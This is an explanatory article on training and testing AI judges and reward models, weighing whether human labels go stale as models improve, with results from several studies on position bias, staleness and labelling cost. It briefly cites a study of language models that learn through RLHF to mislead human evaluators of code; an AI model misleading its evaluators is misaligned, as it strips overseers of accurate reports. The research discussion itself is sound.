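# Training and testing AI judges without human labels: why human annotation falls behind improving models

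## What an AI judge is and the case against human labels

Anyone who builds or uses a language model needs a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. For a sum or a multiple-choice question, a program can compare the answer with a known solution. Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a travel blog post, has no known solution, so developers paid people to read the answers and record which they preferred. Since 2023, developers have given much of this work to other language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model) and compared the models' verdicts with those of people.

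An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. Developers have usually trained judges on human verdicts, and researchers have usually checked them against human verdicts too. Some researchers argue that this dependence cannot last, because human verdicts go out of date as models improve, cost too much on hard tasks and do not carry over to new ones. Whether they are right depends partly on how judges work.

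### What a judge reads and writes

A judge receives a question, two answers and a set of instructions. The instructions in common use tell the model to act impartially and to weigh things like helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. They also tell it to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short comparison and ends with its verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can read off the winner. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this as a mapping:

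(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the answers, C is the written reasoning (which some judges skip) and V is the verdict.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample judgment of two answers to a question about the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers correctly give 35%. The judge lists five criteria, scores both answers out of five on each, and picks the first answer because "percentage difference" is a more specific term than "percentage calculation". This is a weak reason to prefer one correct answer to another, but the format requires the judge to choose one.

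Pairwise comparison is the most common format, but the number of pairings grows quickly as models are added. Ten models need 45 pairings per question, and a hundred need 4,950. Zheng and colleagues also had judges score one answer at a time, which avoids this growth but can miss small differences between answers.

### Reward models

A reward model also grades answers, but it outputs only a score, with no reasoning. Developers build one, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe it, by copying a language model, replacing its last layer with one that produces a single number, and training the result on preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same question with a mark on the better one. Training fits the scores r to the marks through the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

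P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that A is the preferred one. The training penalty is log(1 + e^(r(worse) − r(better))), which comes to 0.31 if A is the marked answer and 1.31 if B is. Reducing the penalty therefore raises the scores of marked answers relative to the answers they were compared with. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself, and scores can't be compared across different questions.

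Reward models are used mainly in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. This loop needs a very large number of scores, so it matters that each one takes little computing. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and "best-of-N" selection, where a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Benchmarks use judges more often. Many leaderboards rank models by the verdicts of one fixed judge. The judge's written reasoning lets a person see why an answer lost, but each verdict takes more computing.

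An AI judge also serves as a reward model when its verdicts are used in training. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of their judge to read a single answer, reason in writing and then give a score from 0 to 10.

### When the order changes the verdict

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 an open-ended question with two answers, the first from GPT-3.5 and the second from Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot. GPT-4 chose the GPT-3.5 answer, calling it more detailed. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's.

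Suppose a person had marked the GPT-3.5 answer as better. The judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, so ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, gives it half a point. Consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, gives it zero. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, a pair counts only if V(Q, R₁, R₂) and V(Q, R₂, R₁) both name the better answer. Consistent accuracy can also separate judges that have the same ordinary accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 50% but has a consistent accuracy of zero, while a judge that flips a coin for each order also averages 50% but gets about 25% of pairs right in both orders.

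The gap is large for real judges too. The larger pairwise J1 judge was right on 72.9% of one set of pairs with the answers in one order and on 72.3% with them swapped, but it was right in both orders on only 61.2%. The same judge can therefore be reported as 73% or 61% accurate, so readers have to check which measure a paper uses. For everyday use, Zheng and colleagues suggest running the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree.

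It is unclear how much of this is still a problem in 2026. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), position bias "has almost disappeared" from this year's judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five slightly older judges pairs of identical answers and found a net preference for either position of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always favouring the same one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), however, four judges had to choose the better of two summaries, and swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

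The conflict probably comes partly from the measures. Opposite preferences cancel out in a net score, so a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero while often reversing itself. The open model GPT-oss 120B seems to be an example. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges and found that this model strayed only 0.037 from an even split between positions, yet it also had the 24% reversal rate on summaries. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed and Soumik's judges could declare a tie, while the summary judges could not. Still, a low bias score seems a poor reason to stop testing both orders.

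### Training a judge and testing one

Checking whether a judge is right requires a ground truth, meaning the verdict that counts as correct in training or testing. It can come from a person, from a program that checks the answers, or from the way someone constructed the pair of answers being compared. A human label is a person's recorded verdict on an answer, or on which of two answers is better, and developers use such labels both to train judges and to test them.

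One use of human labels is in training judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the usual aim as a judge that predicts how people would evaluate an answer. The label supplies only the verdict, so the reasoning has to come from elsewhere. In the methods Singh and colleagues describe, a strong "teacher" model writes several judgments of each pair of answers. The trainers keep the judgments whose verdict matches the label as examples to imitate and, in some methods, use the rest as examples to avoid.

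Researchers also use human labels to test the finished judge. They run it on pairs it has not seen and count how often its verdict matches the label. Comparison with human judgments is still the typical check, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026).

To build *HelpSteer2*, a dataset of human ratings from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took 10,681 prompts and obtained two answers to each. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, and most of the answers came from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed widely on helpfulness. The team discarded about half of all the annotations. At the start, it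 had also removed prompts containing code because the annotators lacked the expertise to rate the answers.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues turned those ratings into preference pairs by scoring each answer with a weighted sum of its five ratings and preferring the higher score. The weights were 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4. An answer rated 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 scores 7.9, so it beats a wordier and slightly less correct one rated 4, 3, 4, 2 and 3, which scores 6.7. The "human" verdict on a pair therefore depends partly on weights that a researcher chose. HelpSteer2 provides data for both training and validation, split 95% to 5%.

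RewardBench is only for testing. Lambert and colleagues assembled 2,985 questions, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning. They looked for pairs with a definite reason for the preference, such as, in coding, a correct program and one with a bug. People verified the pairs. A judge's score is essentially the share of pairs on which it prefers the chosen answer, averaged across categories, so guessing scores 50%.

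RewardBench became the standard benchmark, but it is now less useful. In Norman and colleagues' spring 2026 comparison, the best judge agreed with about 96% of its labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results in actual training. Malik and colleagues built the successor, RewardBench 2, with mostly new questions. Most questions have one right answer among four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the original.

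A substitute for human labels might work for training but not for testing, or the reverse. Training can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels if the errors do not all lean the same way. A test can tolerate fewer, because each wrong label marks down a judge that got the pair right, and the final score does not show that this has happened. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on some older test sets to between 60% and 70%. Using one substitute for both training and testing is also risky, because if it has a systematic fault, the judge learns the fault and then gets credit for it in the test.

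*Self-Taught Evaluators* trains its judge without any human preference labels but tests it on RewardBench, human votes and the validation split of HelpSteer2. Its findings about training therefore still depend on human judgments.

### The argument against human labels

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, a team at Meta, made their case in August 2024, as the reason for training a judge on pairs in which they had deliberately made one answer worse. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

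1. Labels go out of date. People label the answers of the models that exist at the time. Newer models give better answers, so the old labels come to describe answers unlike the ones a judge now has to grade.
2. Hard tasks need experts. In coding and mathematics, only people with the right training can tell which answer is better, and their time is slow to arrange and expensive.
3. New tasks and new criteria need new labels. A criterion is a stated standard for grading, such as correctness, brevity or safety, and verdicts given under one may be no guide to another.
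4. So evaluation needs a source of labels other than people.

This states the argument somewhat more firmly than the original paper does. On the third point, the paper says only that dependence on human data "poses significant challenges for scaling" to new tasks or criteria. It also never presents the conclusion as a necessity. After describing the difficulties, it introduces a method that doesn't use human preferences.

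Each premise could fail while the others hold. The total cost of human labels can be treated as the price of a label, times the number of labels in a set, times the number of tasks and criteria, times the number of occasions on which each set needs replacing. The first premise is about replacement, the second about price, and the third about the number of tasks and criteria. If judges trained on old answers graded new ones well, the first premise would fail, but a developer would still have to pay experts once for every hard task. If ordinary annotators could label code reliably, the second would fail, and replacing outdated labels would be a recurring but modest expense. If a judge trained on one criterion could apply another from a written description, the third would fail, and a single expert-labelled set might serve for many criteria until it went out of date.

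Even if all three premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. The high cost of human labels is a reason to look for another source, but it does not show that one exists or that its labels are good enough to use. The argument is also mainly about training, so removing people from testing as well needs a separate argument.

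## How judgments of older models' answers lose their value

Labels rarely become false with age, but they can become less useful for training a judge when newer models make different mistakes. Suppose that in 2023 an annotator compared two answers to an algebra problem and preferred the correct one to the one with an arithmetic slip. If newer models make fewer slips, their wrong answers are more likely to contain a plausible step that doesn't follow. A judge trained on thousands of pairs like the 2023 one would have had much more training in finding slips than in finding such steps.

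The claim that labels go out of date is mostly that older models' answers become less representative of newer models' answers. Some labels also become false. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes, and people's preferences can shift over time, as they did among the participants in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025).

### What makes data stale

Singh and colleagues treat each input to a judge as a draw from two distributions:

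𝒳 = 𝒬 × ℛ × ℛ

𝒬 is the question distribution, which covers the subjects and difficulty of the questions. ℛ is the response distribution, which covers the answers a set of models produces, including their typical quality, style and errors. ℛ appears twice because the judge compares two answers.

Labelled data are stale when their questions or answers no longer resemble those the judge must now grade. The cost of staleness is the difference between two accuracies, both measured on current questions and answers:

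cost = accuracy of a judge trained on current data − accuracy of a judge trained on old data

The two judges need the same base model, training method and number of training pairs, or the difference will reflect those too.

The distributions of questions and answers can change independently. If a developer releases a better model and users keep asking the same things, only the answers change, and labelling new answers to the old questions brings the data up to date. If users start asking about something new, the data need new questions as well.

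*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's translation service, uses "stale" in a different sense. It calls preference data stale when the preferred answer in many pairs is worse, on most measures of quality, than what the current model would write by itself. A model trained to write answers could get worse by imitating those preferred answers. A judge doesn't imitate the answers it reads, so a pair of poor answers can still help it learn to tell better from worse. The rest of this section uses "stale" in the sense that applies to judges.

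### The shelf-life experiment

Singh and colleagues, most of them at Salesforce, measured how trained judges perform when the answers they evaluate change. Their questions, all with known answers, came from DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in fields from law to physics.

Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, four models were right on 17% to 26% of attempts, and the other five on 42% to 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the same four were right on 34% to 43% of attempts, and the other five on 56% to 69%. The four low scorers became the "weak" group, which represented older models, and the other five became the "strong" group, which represented newer ones.

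The weak and strong groups correspond only loosely to older and newer models. All nine models came out between June 2024 and March 2025, and the weak Ministral 8B is newer than two of the strong models. The strong group also includes much larger models, one with 70 billion parameters, while no weak model has more than 9 billion. The experiment therefore tests what happens when answers improve, whatever the reason.

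Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. The weak and strong data covered the same questions, so a difference between them could not come from one set having harder problems. Training used 70,000 examples for mathematics and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro, and each test set had 2,500 pairs.

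The team turned three models into judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. No judge trained on its own answers. GPT-4o served as the teacher model, and the labels came from the answer key. The team compared three training recipes:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the teacher's correct judgments.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones.
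- SFT+DPO does both at once.

Write Acc_e(J_t) for the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers of type t and tested on answers of type e. The main measures are then:

- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)
- QuestionGen = Acc on questions absent from training − Acc on questions seen in training, with new answers in both cases

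FutureProof compares one judge's performance on old answers with its performance on new ones. RefreshAdvantage compares an old judge with a retrained one on the new answers, so it matches the definition above of the loss from staleness. BackCompatibility makes the same comparison on the old answers.

The Mistral 24B judge, trained with DPO on DeepScaleR, shows how the measures work. These are its consistent accuracies, in percent, on questions it had not seen:

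| Training | Tested on weak answers | Tested on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.75 | 38.03 |
| Weak answers | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Strong answers | 66.30 | 69.73 |
| Weak, then strong | 66.83 | 66.08 |

On questions it had not seen in training, the judge trained on weak answers scored 68.56% on weak answers and 65.36% on strong ones, so FutureProof is −3.2 points. The retrained judge scored 69.73% on strong answers, which makes RefreshAdvantage 4.4 points. It scored 66.30% on weak answers, slightly below the old judge, so BackCompatibility is −2.3 points. The old judge scored 76.57% on weak answers to questions it had seen in training, which makes its QuestionGen −8.0 points.

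### How much accuracy the old data cost

Here are the same measures, in percentage points, for every judge and recipe. The MMLU-Pro results cover only the two Mistral-family judges.

| Measure | DeepScaleR: range | DeepScaleR: mean | MMLU-Pro: range | MMLU-Pro: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | 0.3 to 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 2.7 |
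| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to 2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 to 1.4 | 0.7 |
| QuestionGen | −10.2 to 0.6 | −4.9 | −4.5 to −1.1 | −2.8 |

Every judge trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, and every judge gained from retraining. Ministral 8B with SFT+DPO gained the most, 7.6 points. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to Mistral 24B with DPO, but the accuracies show that judge gained 4.4 points. With 2,500 pairs in a test, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest gains could easily be chance, but it is unlikely that all fifteen results would be gains by chance.

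Still, the loss is modest compared with what the judges gained from the old data. Before any judge training, Mistral 24B scored 38.0% on strong answers. Training on weak answers with DPO raised that by 27.3 points, and training on strong answers raised it by 31.7, so the weak answers gave 86% of the benefit of the strong ones. That share is between 76% and 98% in eight of the nine DeepScaleR cases and less than half in the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. On MMLU-Pro it is between 75% and 89%.

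In this experiment, the data lost some of their value but usually kept most of it, even though the strong models solved roughly twice as many of the mathematics problems as the weak ones. The study compares only two levels of strength, so it is unknown whether a larger change in the answers would reduce the data's value proportionately more.

Stale data may do more harm in a test than in training. The old Mistral judge beats the retrained one on weak DeepScaleR answers, 68.6% to 66.3%, but loses on strong answers, 65.4% to 69.7%. A developer who chose between them with an old test set would pick the worse judge for current models, even though every label in the test was correct. The same reversal occurs in six of the nine DeepScaleR comparisons, though some of the margins are small.

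### Harder pairs or outdated training?

FutureProof mixes two effects when used to measure staleness. A judge may do worse on strong answers because it trained on weak ones, or because strong answers are harder for any judge to grade.

The untrained models help to separate these explanations. They had no judge training to go out of date, yet their accuracy on DeepScaleR also fell between weak and strong answers, by 3.0 points for Llama 8B, 4.7 for Ministral 8B and 2.7 for Mistral 24B. The average drop was 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6. On MMLU-Pro the untrained models fell slightly further than the trained ones. The comparison is rough, because the untrained 8B models scored only a little above the 25% expected from coin-flipping, so their accuracy had less room to fall. But it suggests that much of the drop FutureProof reports comes from harder pairs.

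*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing with a different set-up. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o each answered questions and checked answers, with no special training as judges. The checkers saw one answer at a time and marked it correct or incorrect. As the answering models got stronger, the checkers caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers, while the share of right answers they accepted rose only slightly.

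Prompted judges get instructions but no judge training, so they have no judge-training data to become outdated. They still get less accurate as the models they grade improve. For some strong answering models, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering answers with GPT-4o helped no more than filtering them with Qwen2.5 7B, a far smaller model, and neither helped much. Replacing old labels would not fix this. A judge that was better at solving the problems might help, since checking ability generally rose with solving ability, but on the hardest problems it rose only once the checker was strong enough.

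RefreshAdvantage avoids the difficulty because both judges grade the same strong answers. But strong answers might simply be better training material in general, in which case judges trained on them should also do better on weak answers. On DeepScaleR, they did slightly worse on weak answers on average, which suggests a real mismatch between old training data and new answers. On MMLU-Pro, they did 0.7 points better on weak answers, so perhaps a quarter of the 2.7-point refresh gain there comes from better training material in general.

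Retraining also helped a larger judge, Mistral 24B, which gained 1.1, 4.4 and 5.9 points on DeepScaleR under the three recipes, compared with 2.0, 4.3 and 7.6 for Ministral 8B. But 24 billion parameters is small for a judge in 2026, and a judge that can reliably solve the problem itself probably depends less on which errors it saw in training. None of the trained judges was good enough to test this, since even the best got only 71% of strong pairs right in both orders on new questions.

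### Updating an old judge

Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges trained on weak answers and trained them further on strong answers, for about 1,000 steps compared with 2,800 for a full training run. They conclude that this removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch.

Their accuracies on new questions don't bear this out:

| Judge | Old judge | Old judge, updated | Retrained from scratch |
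|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Mistral 24B | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |

All the figures are for strong DeepScaleR answers. The update closed about half the gap for Llama, a sixth for Mistral 24B and none of it for Ministral. The mistake seems to come from a chart of RefreshAdvantage, the updated judge's gain over the old judge. A value near zero means that the update achieved little, but the paper takes it to mean that little was left to gain.

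FutureProof improved for all three updated judges, but this improvement can also be misleading. For Mistral 24B, the gap between weak and strong answers narrowed from 3.2 points to 0.8, mostly because the judge got 1.7 points worse on weak answers. It got only 0.7 points better on strong ones.

On questions the judges had already seen in training, updating did better and closed between a third and a half of the gap. A longer update or a different setting of the training method might have closed more. The alternative setting the team tried helped Llama further but left the other two judges worse on strong answers than before the update.

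### When the questions change

On DeepScaleR, judges lost more accuracy from a change of questions than from a change of answers. They were less accurate on questions absent from their training in 17 of 18 comparisons, and Mistral 24B lost as much as 10.2 points. Harder questions can't explain much of this, because the untrained models scored about the same on both sets of questions. The largest difference was 1.7 points, and most were below half a point.

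The likely explanation is that judges partly memorise correct answers. In training, a judge sees many pairs of answers to the same problem, with the correct one marked. When the problem comes up again with new answers, the judge may recognise the right final result without checking any reasoning. The training recipes that produced the most accurate judges also tended to produce the largest drops, which fits this explanation. If so, a test that reuses training questions will overstate the judge's accuracy, even if the answers are new.

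*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) had already found that trained judges do well on their own developers' test sets but poorly on other tests. The study examined four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Prometheus, which scores single answers, even beat GPT-4 on its own test, with a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores against GPT-4's 0.74. But when it scored both answers in JudgeLM's pairs and the scores were compared, it was right 54% of the time, against 84% for GPT-4. On a test of conversations with several turns, the four judges scored between 49% and 55%, and GPT-4 scored 67%.

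The four judges did worst on pairs built to mislead, in which the answer that failed to follow the instruction was more fluent or detailed. They scored between 17% and 47% across the sets of these pairs, while guessing would score 50% and GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned general language models into "task-specific" classifiers. As a check, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs only a category, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, close to JudgeLM's own 82.4%.

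These comparisons changed the questions, the answers, the grading format and sometimes the source of the labels together, so they can't show which change caused the losses. The judges were also built on models from 2023. Singh and colleagues separate the causes, use newer base models and find much smaller losses.

### Human labels in a working product

The shelf-life experiment used no human labels. The closest evidence about human labels comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the team trained a new reward model whenever a batch of comparisons arrived. The table gives the percentage of human preferences that each reward model predicted correctly for replies in existing conversations. Guessing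 would score 50%.

| Trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

This loss is far larger than the one in the shelf-life study. The September model beat guessing by 22.5 points on its own batch and by 6 to 8 points on the later ones. On conversations that annotators held with the characters themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to almost exactly 50%.

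However, the pattern suggests that each batch had something particular about it, such as its characters, its users' requests or the models that wrote the replies. The September model lost about 15 points in less than a month and then stayed level. If it had been failing because the chat models kept improving, it should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one. Nie and colleagues also say that each batch seems to contain fairly distinct preferences. They kept their guidelines for annotators largely the same, but over the project they changed some of the specific questions and added features such as image generation. The case shows that human preference data can transfer poorly from one month to the next, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to better answers.

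The bottom row is encouraging for anyone who already has old labels, because they remained useful and did not interfere with the new ones. The team added each new batch to the earlier ones, and the December model did well on all four.

### Why reward models may age faster

Meta's reward models in that table scored one answer at a time. In theory, such models should depend more on their training data than judges that read both answers together do. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model with a "preference model", which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first.

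Suppose a question has three answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.4 between scores and a 90% preference to a gap of 2.2. The comparisons with C therefore put A at 0.4 above C and B at 2.2 above C, which makes B better than A by 1.8, even though people prefer A to B. No set of scores can fit all three preferences, so training produces a compromise that fits the most common comparisons best.

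If weak models usually write C, nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are with C, and B gets the higher score. Once models stop writing C, most comparisons are between A and B, and A gets the higher score. The best-fitting reward model has reversed its ranking of A and B even though people's preferences haven't changed.

A preference model avoids this conflict because it estimates a separate probability for each pair. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, it arrives at 60% for A against B however often C appears. This difference between the two kinds of model disappears if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because one set of scores is then right for every mixture of answers.

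Munos and colleagues caution that, with limited data or an imperfect model, a preference model can still depend on its training data, because it will be less accurate for kinds of answers it rarely saw. The judges in the shelf-life study read both answers and were trained on labels showing which one was correct, which doesn't vary with the mixture of answers. An ideal judge of that kind would have lost nothing from training on weak answers, but the real ones lost about four points on mathematics, so reading both answers is not enough to prevent staleness. Reading both may still reduce staleness, and testing this would require training a reward model and a pairwise judge on the same old data and evaluating both on new answers.

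### What a refresh costs

The labels in the shelf-life study came from answer keys, so the study supports a broader version of the premise about ageing than its defenders need. Any fixed set of labelled answers can go stale, whether the labels came from people, programs or other models. Removing people doesn't stop the ageing, but it can change how much it costs to replace the data.

When the questions have an answer key, refreshing the data is mostly a matter of computing. The developer has the new models answer the old questions, marks the answers by program and pairs right ones with wrong ones. Questions that a model gets right every time drop out, because there is no wrong answer to pair. If the data relies on human labels instead, people have to read and rate all the new answers, as the annotators did for HelpSteer2.

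Dhaipule and colleagues describe Amazon's translation service, which handles millions of pieces of text a month and had a stock of human corrections to the output of older translation systems. Each time the service moved to a stronger model, those corrections matched the new model's output less well. The team decided against paying for new corrections for every model, which it judged "prohibitively expensive".

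They tried to get more out of the old corrections instead. For English to Hindi, they kept about 24,000 that improved style or punctuation, where the new model was still weak. Ordinary DPO on these pairs produced no measurable improvement. The team then changed the training method so that it stopped pushing the model towards the old corrected translations and preserved the model's own way of writing. This raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by 14.9 points according to an AI judge and 13.8 points according to professional translators, but lowered the share that passed the accuracy check by 5.4 and 3.5 points respectively. The experiment shows that people's old verdicts can hold useful information that a standard training method fails to extract. But it trained a translator, not a judge, so it doesn't show whether the same method would work on old judge-training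 data.

Whether a developer should replace existing human labels depends on how much value they have lost as well as the price of new ones. A gain of four points is well worth some computing time, but it may not be worth another round of expert annotation, especially if the old labels still provide most of the benefit and the developer can add a smaller new batch to them.

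## Why people struggle to label hard coding and mathematics answers

The cost of a new round of labels depends on what people have to check. Anyone can say which of two travel posts they prefer, but to label two programs, a person has to work out whether each gives the right output on every input, including inputs nobody has tried.

The argument's second premise, that coding and mathematics need expert labellers, combines the claims that experts are scarce and expensive, that they take a long time to check each answer, and that their verdicts get less accurate as answers get harder to check. Scarcity and slowness only raise the price of a label, because a developer with enough money can hire more experts for longer. Inaccuracy is more serious, because a developer could pay for expert labels and still train a judge on wrong verdicts.

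### What a verdict costs

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues paid people $20 to judge answers to 20 questions from MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. Ten of the 80 were in mathematics and ten in coding. The pay came to about $35 an hour, which implies less than two minutes per question. Most of the 58 labellers were graduate students. They could skip up to five questions and could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions, so they did not always have to check a hard answer unaided.

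Verdicts on programs cost more. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per problem to decide whether a model's solution was correct. With full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. A student who used all ten minutes each time and was always right with full confidence would have earned $54 an hour.

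At those rates, one verdict on each program in a set would cost up to:

| Number of programs | Time at 10 minutes each | Pay at $9 each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83 hours | $4,500 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 hours | $90,000 |
| 70,000 | 11,667 hours | $630,000 |

Wen and colleagues tested people on about as many programs as the top row lists. The number in the bottom row matches the number of mathematics training examples in the shelf-life experiment, and labeling that many programs would take one person nearly six years of full-time work. A developer who wanted three opinions on each program, as NVIDIA had for each answer in HelpSteer2, would need three times as much labor. The estimates use students' rates for short programs. Experienced engineers would presumably charge more, and longer programs would take longer.

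Cost is therefore a much better argument against using human labels to train judges than to test them. Testing a judge on code with human labels takes a few thousand dollars and two weeks of someone's time, which shouldn't stop a developer from doing it.

There is also some direct evidence that human labels for code are scarce. NVIDIA decided to leave code out of HelpSteer2. Wen and colleagues wanted to train a reward model on human judgments of programs, but no large enough dataset existed, so they had to use a substitute.

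Long, open-ended work takes longer to grade than a short program. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes a three-day AI safety competition in September 2026 where the organisers told judges to expect to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including written feedback. At that rate, grading all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours.

### Correctness before style

A labeller who runs out of time still has to give a verdict, and style is quicker to assess than correctness. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that this makes crowd workers' labels unreliable on hard tasks. They start by ranking what a judge should consider:

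1. whether the answer follows the instructions
2. whether it is factually and logically correct
3. whether its style suits people's preferences

Judges should compare two answers first on whether they follow the instructions, then on correctness, and on style only if both are correct. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" should rank above "1+1=2" because it addresses the question, even though it is wrong and "1+1=2" is true. "Madrid" should rank above both, even if it is plainly written.

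Labels based on a weighted sum of ratings can break this rule because, unlike the ranking, the sum lets good presentation make up for an error. With the HelpSteer2 weights that Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used, an answer rated one point lower than another on correctness loses 0.8. If it is also rated one point higher on both coherence and complexity, it gains 1.0 and wins.

Tan and colleagues argue that people can judge instruction-following and style fairly easily, but that correctness gets harder to judge as the problems get harder. A crowd worker with little time and no specialist knowledge may unintentionally put style above correctness by choosing the answer that seems more plausible or is longer. JudgeBench therefore takes its ground truth from questions with checkable answers instead of from human preferences.

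The ranking makes sense for questions with one right answer but is less convincing when correctness comes in degrees. A mathematician may find a proof with one small, fixable slip more useful than a correct proof that nobody can follow, yet a strict ranking would still place the correct proof higher. Even if the ranking is wrong in such cases, the claim about crowd workers could still be true, since it depends on whether people approve wrong answers because they are well presented, which researchers can measure.

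### Agreement is not accuracy

One argument for human labels is that people often agree with each other. On the first part of the MT-Bench questions, two labellers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties included, they agreed 63% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The figures for the second part were similar.

When neither declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 85% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was the better judge, because a judge that usually sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people.

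Zheng and colleagues took crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where unpaid visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. With ties again left out, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of these votes. Because visitors ask their own questions, only one person votes on each pair of answers, so agreement between visitors can't be measured. The visitors and the graduate students also judged different answers, so the similar percentages don't show that the crowd was as good as the experts.

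Agreement was also easier to reach because the models in MT-Bench differed so much in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chatbot training. GPT-4 and the labellers agreed only about 70% of the time on pairs of models of similar quality, but almost always on the most unequal pairs. A developer comparing two strong models in 2026 is usually comparing models of similar quality, where agreement is harder to reach.

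Even annotators who agree closely can make the same mistakes. In the programming task run by Wen and colleagues, students' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with whether the program worked (0.49). The students seem to have relied on the same shortcut. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so most of them could miss a program that failed only on complicated inputs.

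This is a problem for anyone who uses agreement to check label quality. Taking the majority label from more labellers removes mistakes that people make independently, but not mistakes that most of them share.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

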